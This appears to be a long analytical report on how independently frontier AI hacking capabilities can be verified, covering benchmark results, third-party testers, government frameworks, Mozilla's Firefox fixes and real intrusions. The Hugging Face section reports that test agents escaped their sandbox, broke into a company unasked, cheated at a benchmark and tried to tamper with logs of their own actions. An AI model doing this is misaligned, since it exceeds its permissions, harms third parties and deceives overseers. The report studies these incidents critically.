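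In July 2026, UK AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, narrower than the six to ten months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate is based on two Chinese models and two kinds of test.

| Open model | Narrow cyber tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
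| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

The headline estimate of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 well but is too low for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model for hacking even when it came out, and V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on the range, so V4-Pro must have been more than seven months behind the frontier on long attacks. How far open models as a group trail depends on the best of them, which changes every few months.

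These results, especially those on the range, considerably limit the scope of DeepSeek's claim to be about two months behind, although DeepSeek was not measuring hacking specifically.

UK AISI has far fewer ranges than tasks, so it is reluctant to conclude from the larger gap on the range that open models are worse at long attacks than at short puzzles. It also can't tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stopped. It may have lacked a skill that the next step required, or lost track of what it was doing. If it lacked only one skill, the next version could get much further very quickly.

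The 70 narrow tasks are also biased, because 43 of them are at the two easiest levels, where good models are hard to tell apart. To check whether its small token budget was responsible for the result, UK AISI ran its full set of 96 tasks and gave each model 20 times as many tokens. The open models still matched the same closed ones. UK AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. Safeguards had almost no effect, since V4-Pro refused only a few tasks and UK AISI could still complete the test.

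Open models were also cheaper at the same quality. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, the closed model Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28, a 45-fold difference. These tasks were easier for the models, since they solved them every time, and the costs are based on developers' advertised prices. Still, an attacker who needs only that level of ability has little reason to pay for a closed model, and can use the savings to attack more targets.

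Kimi K3 came out too late for UK AISI to include it, but its results on The Last Ones show roughly how it compares. It averaged 17 steps, just above Opus 4.6's 16 in February's version and well below Mythos Preview's 22. That would put it three to five months behind the frontier on this range. Runs vary so widely that a one-step difference means little by itself, but Kimi K3 also finished the range once, which Opus 4.6 never did. The gap to the frontier had at least not widened, and it may have shrunk for long attacks.

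The gap could widen again. UK AISI notes that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If the lag of four to seven months holds, open models would match Mythos Preview's April results between August and November 2026, and GPT-6 Astra between January and early April 2027. An open model as strong as GPT-6 Astra could do what Astra did on Zero Energy, and no company could switch the model's safeguards back on.

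## How independent are the outside checks?

The outside checks that companies cite differ in who runs them. A government institute may test a model before release, as AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. A private firm may work with the developer, as Irregular did on GPT-6 Astra. A company may also run an outsider's test itself. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, 2026) describes how Reflection, an American company that releases open models, did this with Beam. Academics may build a public test and run it on models already on the market, as Liu and colleagues at Fudan University did with AgentCyberRange.

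| | Government institute | Private tester | Company running an outsider's test | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | AISI on GPT-6.2 Astra | Irregular on GPT-6 Astra | Reflection on Beam | AgentCyberRange |
| Who chooses the tests | AISI | Irregular wrote them; unstated who picked them for Astra | Irregular wrote them; Reflection chose the scaffold | The researchers |
| Who sees the raw results | AISI | Irregular; unstated how much OpenAI sees | Reflection | The researchers |
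| Who publishes | AISI | Irregular and OpenAI; unstated whether OpenAI must approve | Reflection | The researchers |
| Who pays | The British government | Unstated | Unstated, though Reflection calls Irregular a vendor | Presumably the researchers, as ordinary customers |

AISI comes closest to full independence, but it depends on companies for access to unreleased models. A company that disliked one report could withhold its next model, so even a government institute has some reason to be tactful.

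The gaps in the table matter most for Irregular, which writes only that it "worked with OpenAI". Its article deserves less trust if OpenAI could have stopped its publication, because readers would then see only the assessments that suited OpenAI, however carefully Irregular had carried them out. It isn't obvious which result a company would prefer, since a high score helps to sell a model and a low one makes it easier to release.

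### What Irregular found

Irregular works with several leading AI companies. It had evaluated OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 models and several generations of Claude by the time Claude Opus 4.5 came out, according to its *A Frontier Fortnight*. Anthropic also used Irregular's difficulty scale, SOLVE, in its own tests of Opus 4.5. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends that scale from single exploits to whole operations. Because companies share one firm's tests and scales, a mistake in them could affect several system cards.

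Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a suite of the same name, in which each challenge has three fixed parts. The environment is the system under attack. The objective is a security outcome, such as reading a protected file, which the model proves by recovering a hidden value. The configuration sets the model's starting access, tools and budget. The model has to find its own route, and Irregular doesn't know the solution when it builds the challenge.

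Irregular has to predict how hard each challenge will be. It considers how closely researchers have already examined the code, how strong the defences are, and how many steps an attack would probably need. After the models attempt the challenges, it compares its predictions with their results. Experts also review partial successes, such as when a model finds a real flaw but can't use it to achieve the required outcome.

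The table brings together the results for Astra and its predecessor on FrontierCyber, CyScenarioBench and the Atomic Challenges, which are Irregular's short, single-skill tasks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | None | None |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
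| Atomic: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Irregular doesn't say how many challenges are Easy, Medium or Hard, but the percentages limit how many there could be of each. If they are shares of challenges solved, at most about 40 of Astra's 86 successes were on Easy challenges, so more than half were on Medium or Hard ones. Astra's lead therefore doesn't come mainly from the Easy challenges.

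The successes varied a lot in importance, which a count of solved challenges doesn't show. In a widely used open-source database, Astra found a previously unknown flaw, still present in the latest version, that let it run its own code on the server. On an up-to-date phone, it found a way for an app with permission to read text messages to also change or delete them. Both are real security failures, but the first could expose a company's data, while the second is a much narrower problem.

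FrontierCyber uses current software, so a challenge can become easier as flaws and techniques become public. Irregular therefore considers two models comparable only if they face the same snapshot (a fixed version of the suite) at the same time, and it wants testers to report the date. The Astra article confirms that both models faced the same snapshot but gives no dates. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes an earlier assessment of Sol on the same three suites. If Irregular reused those runs, Astra may have had a slightly easier test, although that seems unlikely to explain a rise from 34 to 86.

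Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems", because the model could "consistently" find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets. "Consistently" is generous, since the model failed 140 of 226 challenges. But Irregular also reported that it saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", and it published the flat result on evasion. In both the Sol and the Astra assessments, it thanked OpenAI for its commitment to testing, which auditors don't usually do when writing about the companies they audit.

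### Does Irregular contradict OpenAI?

OpenAI's definition of Critical requires exploits against "many hardened" systems. Both companies can be right, even though Irregular's remark about fully hardened targets seems to conflict with OpenAI's rating.

OpenAI's experts and Irregular may have given Astra different resources. OpenAI's experts supplied source code and up to 64 subordinate agents, while Irregular hasn't published the budget or access Astra had for each target. Astra may have failed in Irregular's tests on systems it could have broken into with more time or information.

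The word "fully" could also explain the difference. A system can be well protected without having every defence switched on, and OpenAI's definition requires only that targets be "hardened". Irregular doesn't define "fully hardened" or say how many targets it covers. If the term covers only the seven Elite challenges, Astra could have failed them all through bad luck, even with a fair chance of solving each. If it also covers dozens of the Hard challenges, the failures are much stronger evidence of a limit to Astra's ability.

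Irregular's finding weakens OpenAI's case for the word "many". Irregular tried Astra on many more challenges than OpenAI's experts have described, and none of Astra's successes was against a target that Irregular regards as fully hardened. So when OpenAI announced the rating, the published successes against the best-defended systems came from tests that OpenAI had designed and supervised. Irregular could clear up much of the uncertainty by publishing how many fully hardened targets it tried, without revealing details of any flaw.

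### A company runs the outsider's test

For the Beam report, Reflection ran 50 of Irregular's challenges itself, ten from CyScenarioBench and 40 from the Atomic suite. Beam worked without human help and could issue up to 1,000 commands per challenge. It got credit only for the exact flag, which a platform verified. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but not the single expert challenge. The models Reflection compared each solved between one and six of the 14 hard challenges, and Beam had the second-highest number.

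This arrangement has advantages. A model must find the flag to solve a challenge, so a lenient grader can't raise its score. The challenges are private, so Beam is unlikely to have memorised the solutions. Reflection could also run other companies' models on the same challenges. The best two solved 31 of the 50 and the weakest solved six.

Reflection was testing whether Beam was safe enough to release, and a low score helped support the "Limited" risk rating it gave the model. Reflection therefore had less reason than an attacker to draw out Beam's full ability. Abdulhamid and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger scaffold could raise the score significantly, and that Reflection had not tuned its own for security work. They argue that this doesn't affect the rating, because Beam's success rate drops steeply from medium to hard challenges.

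Beam missed five of the 14 easy challenges, while most of the models solved all or nearly all of them. Yet Beam did better than almost every other model on the hard ones. A model that can solve hard challenges presumably has the skills for easy ones, so the scaffold may have lowered Beam's score. But the numbers are small, and Beam's high rank on the hard challenges could be luck.

Irregular also evaluated Beam separately. The model's average success on individual tasks ranged from 43% to 60%, depending on the category, and it completed none of the CyScenarioBench scenarios. Irregular judged that Beam could give skilled people limited help with narrow tasks, and that "in its tested form" it did not materially alter the threat. This agrees with Reflection's own results, which is reassuring. But Beam is an open model, so other people will also use it in forms Irregular did not test, since they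 can retrain it or build a better scaffold.

Even if the test had been fully independent, Reflection would still have decided what the score meant. Its framework rates a model "Limited" if the model doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. As other open models improve, Reflection could release a much more capable model with the same rating.

Readers also can't easily compare Beam with Astra, although both were tested using Irregular's tasks. Astra was tested on 22 Atomic Challenges and Beam on 40. The CyScenarioBench tasks may have differed too, as they did between OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests.

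### An open alternative

Liu and colleagues put AgentCyberRange online, along with the software that runs it, so anyone can repeat their tests or look for mistakes. One part has 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. The other has eight simulated company networks with 156 machines, 113 of them decoys that play no part in the attack. Some of the networks include antivirus software or an AI agent that plays the defender and reacts to suspicious activity, which makes them more demanding in this respect than AISI's Zero Energy, where nobody responded to alerts. The grading software checks for evidence on the target itself, not in the model's own report.

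The table gives average success over three runs, without hints.

| Model | Web applications | Company networks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 11.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.0% | 5.7% |

Liu and colleagues had to test the models with their safeguards on. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue in 12 network runs, and they left those runs out of its score. The test included three runs on each of eight networks, so if all 12 refusals came in this part, half of the model's 24 runs are missing. The remaining runs may have been on easier or harder networks than average, which makes the comparison with GPT-5.5 doubtful. A tester with a version that doesn't refuse could have avoided this problem.

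Academics may also lack access to the most worrying models. Liu and colleagues cite Mythos Preview at the start of their paper as an example of what AI can now do, but the Claude model they tested was Opus 4.7. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

The time limits were also fairly tight. Each model had two hours and 500 steps per network, while GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed more than 15 hours for Zero Energy. The scores therefore cover only short runs, and an attacker who allowed more time might get further. Because the test is public, another group can raise the limits and see what changes.

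Because AgentCyberRange is open, its tasks will probably end up in models' training data, making it less informative over time. Private tests like Irregular's should stay informative longer, but outsiders have to trust the people who run them.

### Why outsiders often can't repeat a result

To check Irregular's result of 86 out of 226, a university would need the firm's test set, which Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes as proprietary. The university would also need the tested version of Astra, which ordinary customers can't get.

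It couldn't check the individual successes either. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the people who can fix them and leaves out technical details because some of the flaws may still be present in systems in use. OpenAI does the same for its own browser and operating-system tests. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI is withholding even the names of the products while they may remain unpatched.

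Even Irregular could not repeat its own result exactly. It can restore an old snapshot, but once someone has published the flaw, a later model might solve the same challenge from memory.

There are strong security reasons for most of this secrecy. If Irregular published details of an unpatched flaw in a popular database, attackers could immediately use them against people who had no part in the test. If a company released a model without safeguards so that anyone could check its claims, it would create the danger that the tests are supposed to measure.

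However, testers keep more secret than security requires. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the number of attempts, the budget, the dates of the runs, or who paid for the test and who could veto publication. Testers could also publish many of the details about a flaw once users have installed the fix. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The objection applies equally to claims about what AI can do.

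When the details are too dangerous to publish, a second vetted tester can repeat part of the work in private. AISI's Zero Energy test served much the same purpose for OpenAI's Critical ratings, but it was a different test, so it didn't reproduce OpenAI's results.

### What governments can require

In Britain and the United States, early testing has depended on agreement. Companies let AISI test unreleased models voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release. The American centre has since changed its name again, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. (NIST is the US standards agency, to which the centre belongs.)

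On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that added a classified process. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop secret benchmarks of cyber ability and decide at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and defends government networks, makes that decision after consulting other officials.

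The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a company can ask whether a model it is developing would be covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The order does not require companies to get a licence or approval to release a model.

A company can decline to share an unreleased model, but Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that it can't opt out of the NSA's assessment, and that the government may not tell it the result. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objected that being labelled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all". He has a point, although the order attaches no duty to the label. If the company didn't cooperate, the NSA would presumably have to wait until it could get the model some other way, for instance after release.

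The White House met its 1 August deadline for a framework for voluntary tests of AI models' hacking abilities, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But officials would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

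Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the records. The government produced 132 pages, which the AI commentator Gary Marcus says reveal the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group. The NSA may well have a view on whether Astra is as dangerous as OpenAI thinks, but the public has not seen it.

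The American centre's own work has also become less public. A government tester can be independent of AI companies and still depend on the politicians it answers to. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described reports that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. The centre still published the Kimi K3 assessment with UK AISI in July. By November it had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't, but guidance on methods doesn't show how a particular model performed.

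The European Commission has the strongest legal powers of the three governments. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through experts it appoints, and restrict their sale in the EU. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access to a model. The power to evaluate is meant for checking whether a developer is complying with the law or for investigating a serious risk across the EU, so a company doesn't need to pass a Commission hacking test before each launch.

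## What do flaws found in real software and real intrusions add?

Software maintainers and the victims of break-ins can also check what AI companies claim. A maintainer has to decide whether a reported flaw is worth fixing, and a victim has to find out what an intruder did, so both have their own reasons to get the answer right. Their evidence supports the broad claim that models can find unknown flaws and break into real networks. It is much less useful for estimating how often models succeed, because nobody set the budget in advance or counted the attempts.

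### What Anthropic claimed in April 2026

In April, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described three of them at length in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash machines remotely. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many services use to process video, was not critical and would be hard to exploit. The third was in an unnamed program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, and Mythos Preview could not write a working exploit for it.

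Finding flaws that people had missed for a long time is impressive, but Carlini and colleagues did not show that any of the three would give an attacker control of a machine. The exploits Mythos Preview wrote for other flaws are better evidence of danger. One took full control of a server over a network without logging in, and others turned an ordinary Linux account into full control of the computer. Another combined four flaws to escape a browser's sandbox.

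The clearest comparison between Mythos Preview and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, used flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had already fixed. Opus 4.6 wrote a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. These exploits attacked the engine alone, without the browser's other defences, so Anthropic had not found 181 ways to take over Firefox. Another test covered about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Mythos Preview hijacked ten fully patched programs, and Opus 4.6 hijacked none.

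Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. If this is typical, it matters a great deal for judging how much models help novices. But they don't say how many engineers tried and got nothing, and an engineer at an AI company is not much like the novice most safety frameworks refer to.

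Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for securing important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June roughly 50 partners in the programme had used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a larger access programme for security professionals.

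### From a reported flaw to a released fix

A reported flaw means little until it has passed several checks. Someone first reproduces it to confirm that it exists. The maintainers then decide whether it affects security or is an ordinary bug, rate its severity, and write and release a fix. The number of flaws usually falls at each stage, so any count needs to be labeled with the stage it comes from.

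The number of bugs a company can truthfully report depends on which ones it counts, as Anthropic's earlier work on Firefox shows. Carlini and colleagues write that they sent Mozilla 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6 and that all were true positives. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla confirmed 22 of the 112 as security-sensitive and rated 14 of those as high severity. Both accounts can be right, since a bug can be real without being a security problem.

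In April, most of the thousands of flaws Anthropic said it had found had passed few of these checks. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them. Anthropic therefore kept the details of the rest private and, for some, published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had written the document by April. This is a good way to prevent a company from inventing findings later, but it doesn't show that a flaw is real or severe.

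Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them, and a rating within one level in 98%. Anthropic estimated from this that it had found more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. With 198 reports, chance is a minor concern (the Wilson interval for the 89% is about 84% to 93%). Selection is a bigger concern, because Anthropic sends its most severe findings to human reviewers first. The 198 were therefore probably not a random sample, and the model's ratings may be less reliable on the other reports.

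The low rate of false alarms also applies only to a limited range of flaws. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because a standard tool can confirm them automatically. No such tool exists for mistakes in the logic of a website's login system, so a person usually has to check what the model reports.

Costs are also easy to misread. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that it was one of a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000. Those runs also produced several dozen other findings. If there were about 50 findings in all, the average cost per finding was about $400.

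### What Mozilla confirmed

Mozilla is the most useful outside source on Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws, because it had to fix what the model found. In April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities from its first evaluation of the model. According to Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026), people had been arguing for two weeks about whether Mythos Preview was a turning point or a fairly normal improvement that Anthropic was hyping. The number of vulnerabilities alone was not enough to settle the debate, but in May, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) added their severity ratings.

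| | Claude Opus 4.6, from February | Claude Mythos Preview, in Firefox 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws fixed | 22 | 271 |
| Rated high | 14 | 180 |
| Rated lower | 8 | 91 |
| Share rated high | 64% | 66% |

Mythos Preview found about twelve times as many flaws as Opus 4.6, but the share that Mozilla rated high severity was nearly the same.

Mozilla rates a flaw high-severity if a user could trigger it by ordinary browsing. It generally relies on the kind of crash the flaw causes and assumes that someone could exploit it with enough effort, without building an exploit to check. This is sensible for a maintainer, who would rather fix a harmless flaw than argue about it, but it means that 180 high-severity flaws can't be counted as 180 working attacks. Firefox also has several layers of defence, and an attacker usually needs to combine flaws to get through them. Several of the dozen reports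 Mozilla made public describe ways out of the browser's sandbox that work only if the attacker has already broken into it by other means.

Mozilla could also see from the logs which attacks had failed. Some years earlier, human researchers had repeatedly escaped the sandbox in a similar way, and Mozilla had changed Firefox's design to prevent such escapes instead of fixing each case. Mythos Preview tried many times to escape this way and never succeeded. Benchmark scores don't record this kind of failure, although knowing about it would help a defender a lot in deciding where to spend money.

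The model also had help from Mozilla, which built software that assigned agents to particular files, made them demonstrate each flaw with a test, and removed duplicates. Mozilla's engineers improved this system over several months. Finding flaws became easy enough that fixing them was now the harder part, and more than 100 people contributed code to the fixes. Firefox received 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Outsiders had reported 41 of the flaws fixed that April.

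### Would an older model have found the same flaws?

Mozilla said in April that it had seen no flaw "that couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher". This fits fairly well with Anthropic's earlier claim that models could surpass all but the most skilled humans. The more serious objection is that cheaper or older models might have found much the same flaws if someone had put as much effort into using them.

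A good deal of evidence supports this. Mozilla's comparison of 22 flaws with 271 was not a controlled experiment, because its software had improved in between, and Mozilla credits better techniques as well as better models for the change. Before Mozilla had Mythos Preview, it tried Opus 4.6 in its own system, and that model also found an "impressive amount" of unknown flaws. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders without access to Mythos Preview to use Opus 4.6, which found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. The UK Government tried several approaches on its own code and concluded that many models at or near the frontier scan code about equally well if the surrounding system is good.

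However, Mythos Preview searched Firefox after Mozilla had fixed the flaws Opus 4.6 found, so the easier ones were presumably gone. Mozilla also found that a better model improved every stage of its system, including demonstrating and explaining each flaw.

Anthropic replies that finding flaws was never its main concern. Cheng and colleagues write that they worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine those into complete attacks. It would take an enormous difference in scaffolding to explain the gap between 2 and 181 working exploits. The reply is persuasive about why Anthropic restricted the model, but less persuasive as a defence of its publicity, which led with the thousands of flaws.

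A fair test of the objection would change only the model and count false alarms as well as real flaws. Testers could easily make a small model look too good by giving it only the few lines of code that contain the flaw, since most of the difficulty is knowing where to look. They should also show it the repaired code, because a model that reports a flaw in both versions has not identified the real one.

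### The November 2025 espionage campaign

Flaws found by cooperative researchers show what a model could do for an attacker, while reports of real intrusions show how attackers have used one. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) says that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* put the number of breached organisations at 30 or more, several times as many as Anthropic confirmed.

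Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. But people chose the targets, when to attack and what to steal, and a few minutes spent on those decisions can matter more than hours of scanning.

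The estimate also seems to leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building the software that directed Claude was the hardest part of the system and that people had built it. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI. On his account, AI let a few skilled people do the work of many, which is alarming even if the attack was not autonomous.

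Claude was also unreliable. It often overstated its findings, and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic regarded this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It volunteered this information even though it makes Claude look less capable, which gives the rest of its account some credibility.

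Several security specialists were unconvinced. Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. Investigators normally publish these, as *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cyber defence agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the campaign but wrote that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had really accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done.

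Klein answered that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others. That helps those organisations, but everyone else has to take the company's word. Beaumont also complained that existing tools could already do all of this. That doesn't really contradict Anthropic, which had reported that the group relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools. Anthropic's claim was that the attack took little human labour. Indicators of compromise could have confirmed that someone attacked these organisations, but the evidence that Claude did most of the work is in Anthropic's own logs, which an outside investigator would have had to read to check this claim.

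The campaign is therefore decent evidence of what skilled people could do with a 2025 model, but only weak evidence of what the model could do alone. It also shows that Claude's safeguards failed for a while. It provides no evidence about the model's own propensity to attack, because people directed the campaign throughout.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, by contrast, nobody directed the attack. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not yet know which model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, with their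 safeguards reduced.

The agents had used a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers to get from OpenAI's test environment to the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code in 41 of the worker processes on Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, and Hugging Face's access controls blocked one Sol agent when it tried to go further.

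METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, read about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's invitation. They told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had at first thought the agents were after the answers to the test. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood, writes that the agents developed a universal way to cheat at ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheating. METR (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating with one another, and that some 700 of them joined the attack.

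This incident is in some ways stronger evidence of ability than any benchmark result. The target was a working company with a security team, nobody had planted a way in, and the agents didn't have the source code of everything they attacked. But they also had advantages that an agent in a single test run lacks. Hundreds of them shared discoveries for days, with a far larger computing budget than OpenAI's customers get, and they found working passwords that Hugging Face users had accidentally left in public. The incident shows that such a group can break into such a company, but not how likely one agent would be to succeed. It wasn't a planned test, so no success rate can be calculated.

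The agents' reasons for attacking are evidence of propensity. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, and some ExploitGym tasks may be impossible. Forlini reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from the hardest 22%. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, who objected to headlines about a rogue AI. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, adding that it had cheated. He is right that there was no sign of malice, but his description seems too generous. OpenAI had not asked the agents to break into another company, and according to a later finding, they tried to tamper with logs of their own actions.

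OpenAI's part in the affair mostly concerns how it contained its agents. On 27 June, after a security alert, its staff found agents misusing an internal server during an ExploitGym run and decided not to stop the run. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over that server. They took it offline, fixed the problems they knew about and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet the next day. OpenAI didn't connect its own models with the break-in until 20 July, a week after it had ended. An equally capable model in a better-monitored environment might have done no harm, so these lapses shouldn't count as evidence of the model's skill. The escape is a partial exception, because it required a previously unknown flaw.

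OpenAI says the protections in its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe, though the incident did not test this claim. If the claim is true, a customer would have had trouble repeating the activity on purpose.

Other cases involve less skill. During the same events, OpenAI's agents used publicly exposed login details to get into four accounts on four other services, and OpenAI found a few more such cases in other tests. These cases are quite good evidence of what an agent will do unasked, but not of advanced hacking. In AISI's own incident that month, agents also reached real people and projects from a test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that Anthropic had reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

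### The UK government tries the models on its own code

Defenders can learn about the models by using them. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes weekly sessions at which nine public bodies used frontier models to search their published code, with specialists from AISI and the NCSC. In a month they made 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, about £32 each. Some could have let attackers bypass a login, read private data or run their own code on government systems. The teams fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

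These figures need the same care as Anthropic's. The UK Government gives no breakdown by severity, and some of the findings were already known and made harmless by other controls. The £13,000 also excludes staff costs. In one team, a person checked every line the models flagged, and that person's time may well have cost more than the tokens. Still, the code was public, so an attacker could have run the same search for the same low price.

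Teams got their best results by giving models narrow jobs within a larger process. One team used a chain of six agents, each required to challenge the previous one's conclusions. In one case, an agent lowered the rating of a finding after discovering a backup protection. Another team ran ordinary scanning tools first, then had the model look for minor findings that could combine into a serious one. The models could follow a weakness from one service to another, which traditional scanners can't do.

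The government's main lesson was that how the teams used a model mattered more than which model they chose. The teams didn't run a controlled comparison, so this is partly an impression, although AISI's research supports it. It also applies only to finding flaws, because the teams had no reason to write the kind of exploits on which models differ most. Like Mozilla, the teams found that agents produced possible flaws far faster than people could check them, and each real flaw still had to wait for someone to fix it.

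### Did the test scores predict any of this?

The scores were most informative about exploit-writing. Mythos Preview's large lead over Claude Opus 4.7 on ExploitBench agrees well with Anthropic's comparison on Firefox, but both tests involve JavaScript engines, so they are not very independent. No score could have predicted that 271 flaws would be found in Firefox, because that number depends on how many flaws the program had and how hard Mozilla looked.

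Tests of unaided models underestimated what people could do with those models. When the espionage group was at work in September 2025, no model had yet completed AISI's simulated corporate network by itself. The group still got into several real organisations because it supplied the planning and checking that Claude lacked.

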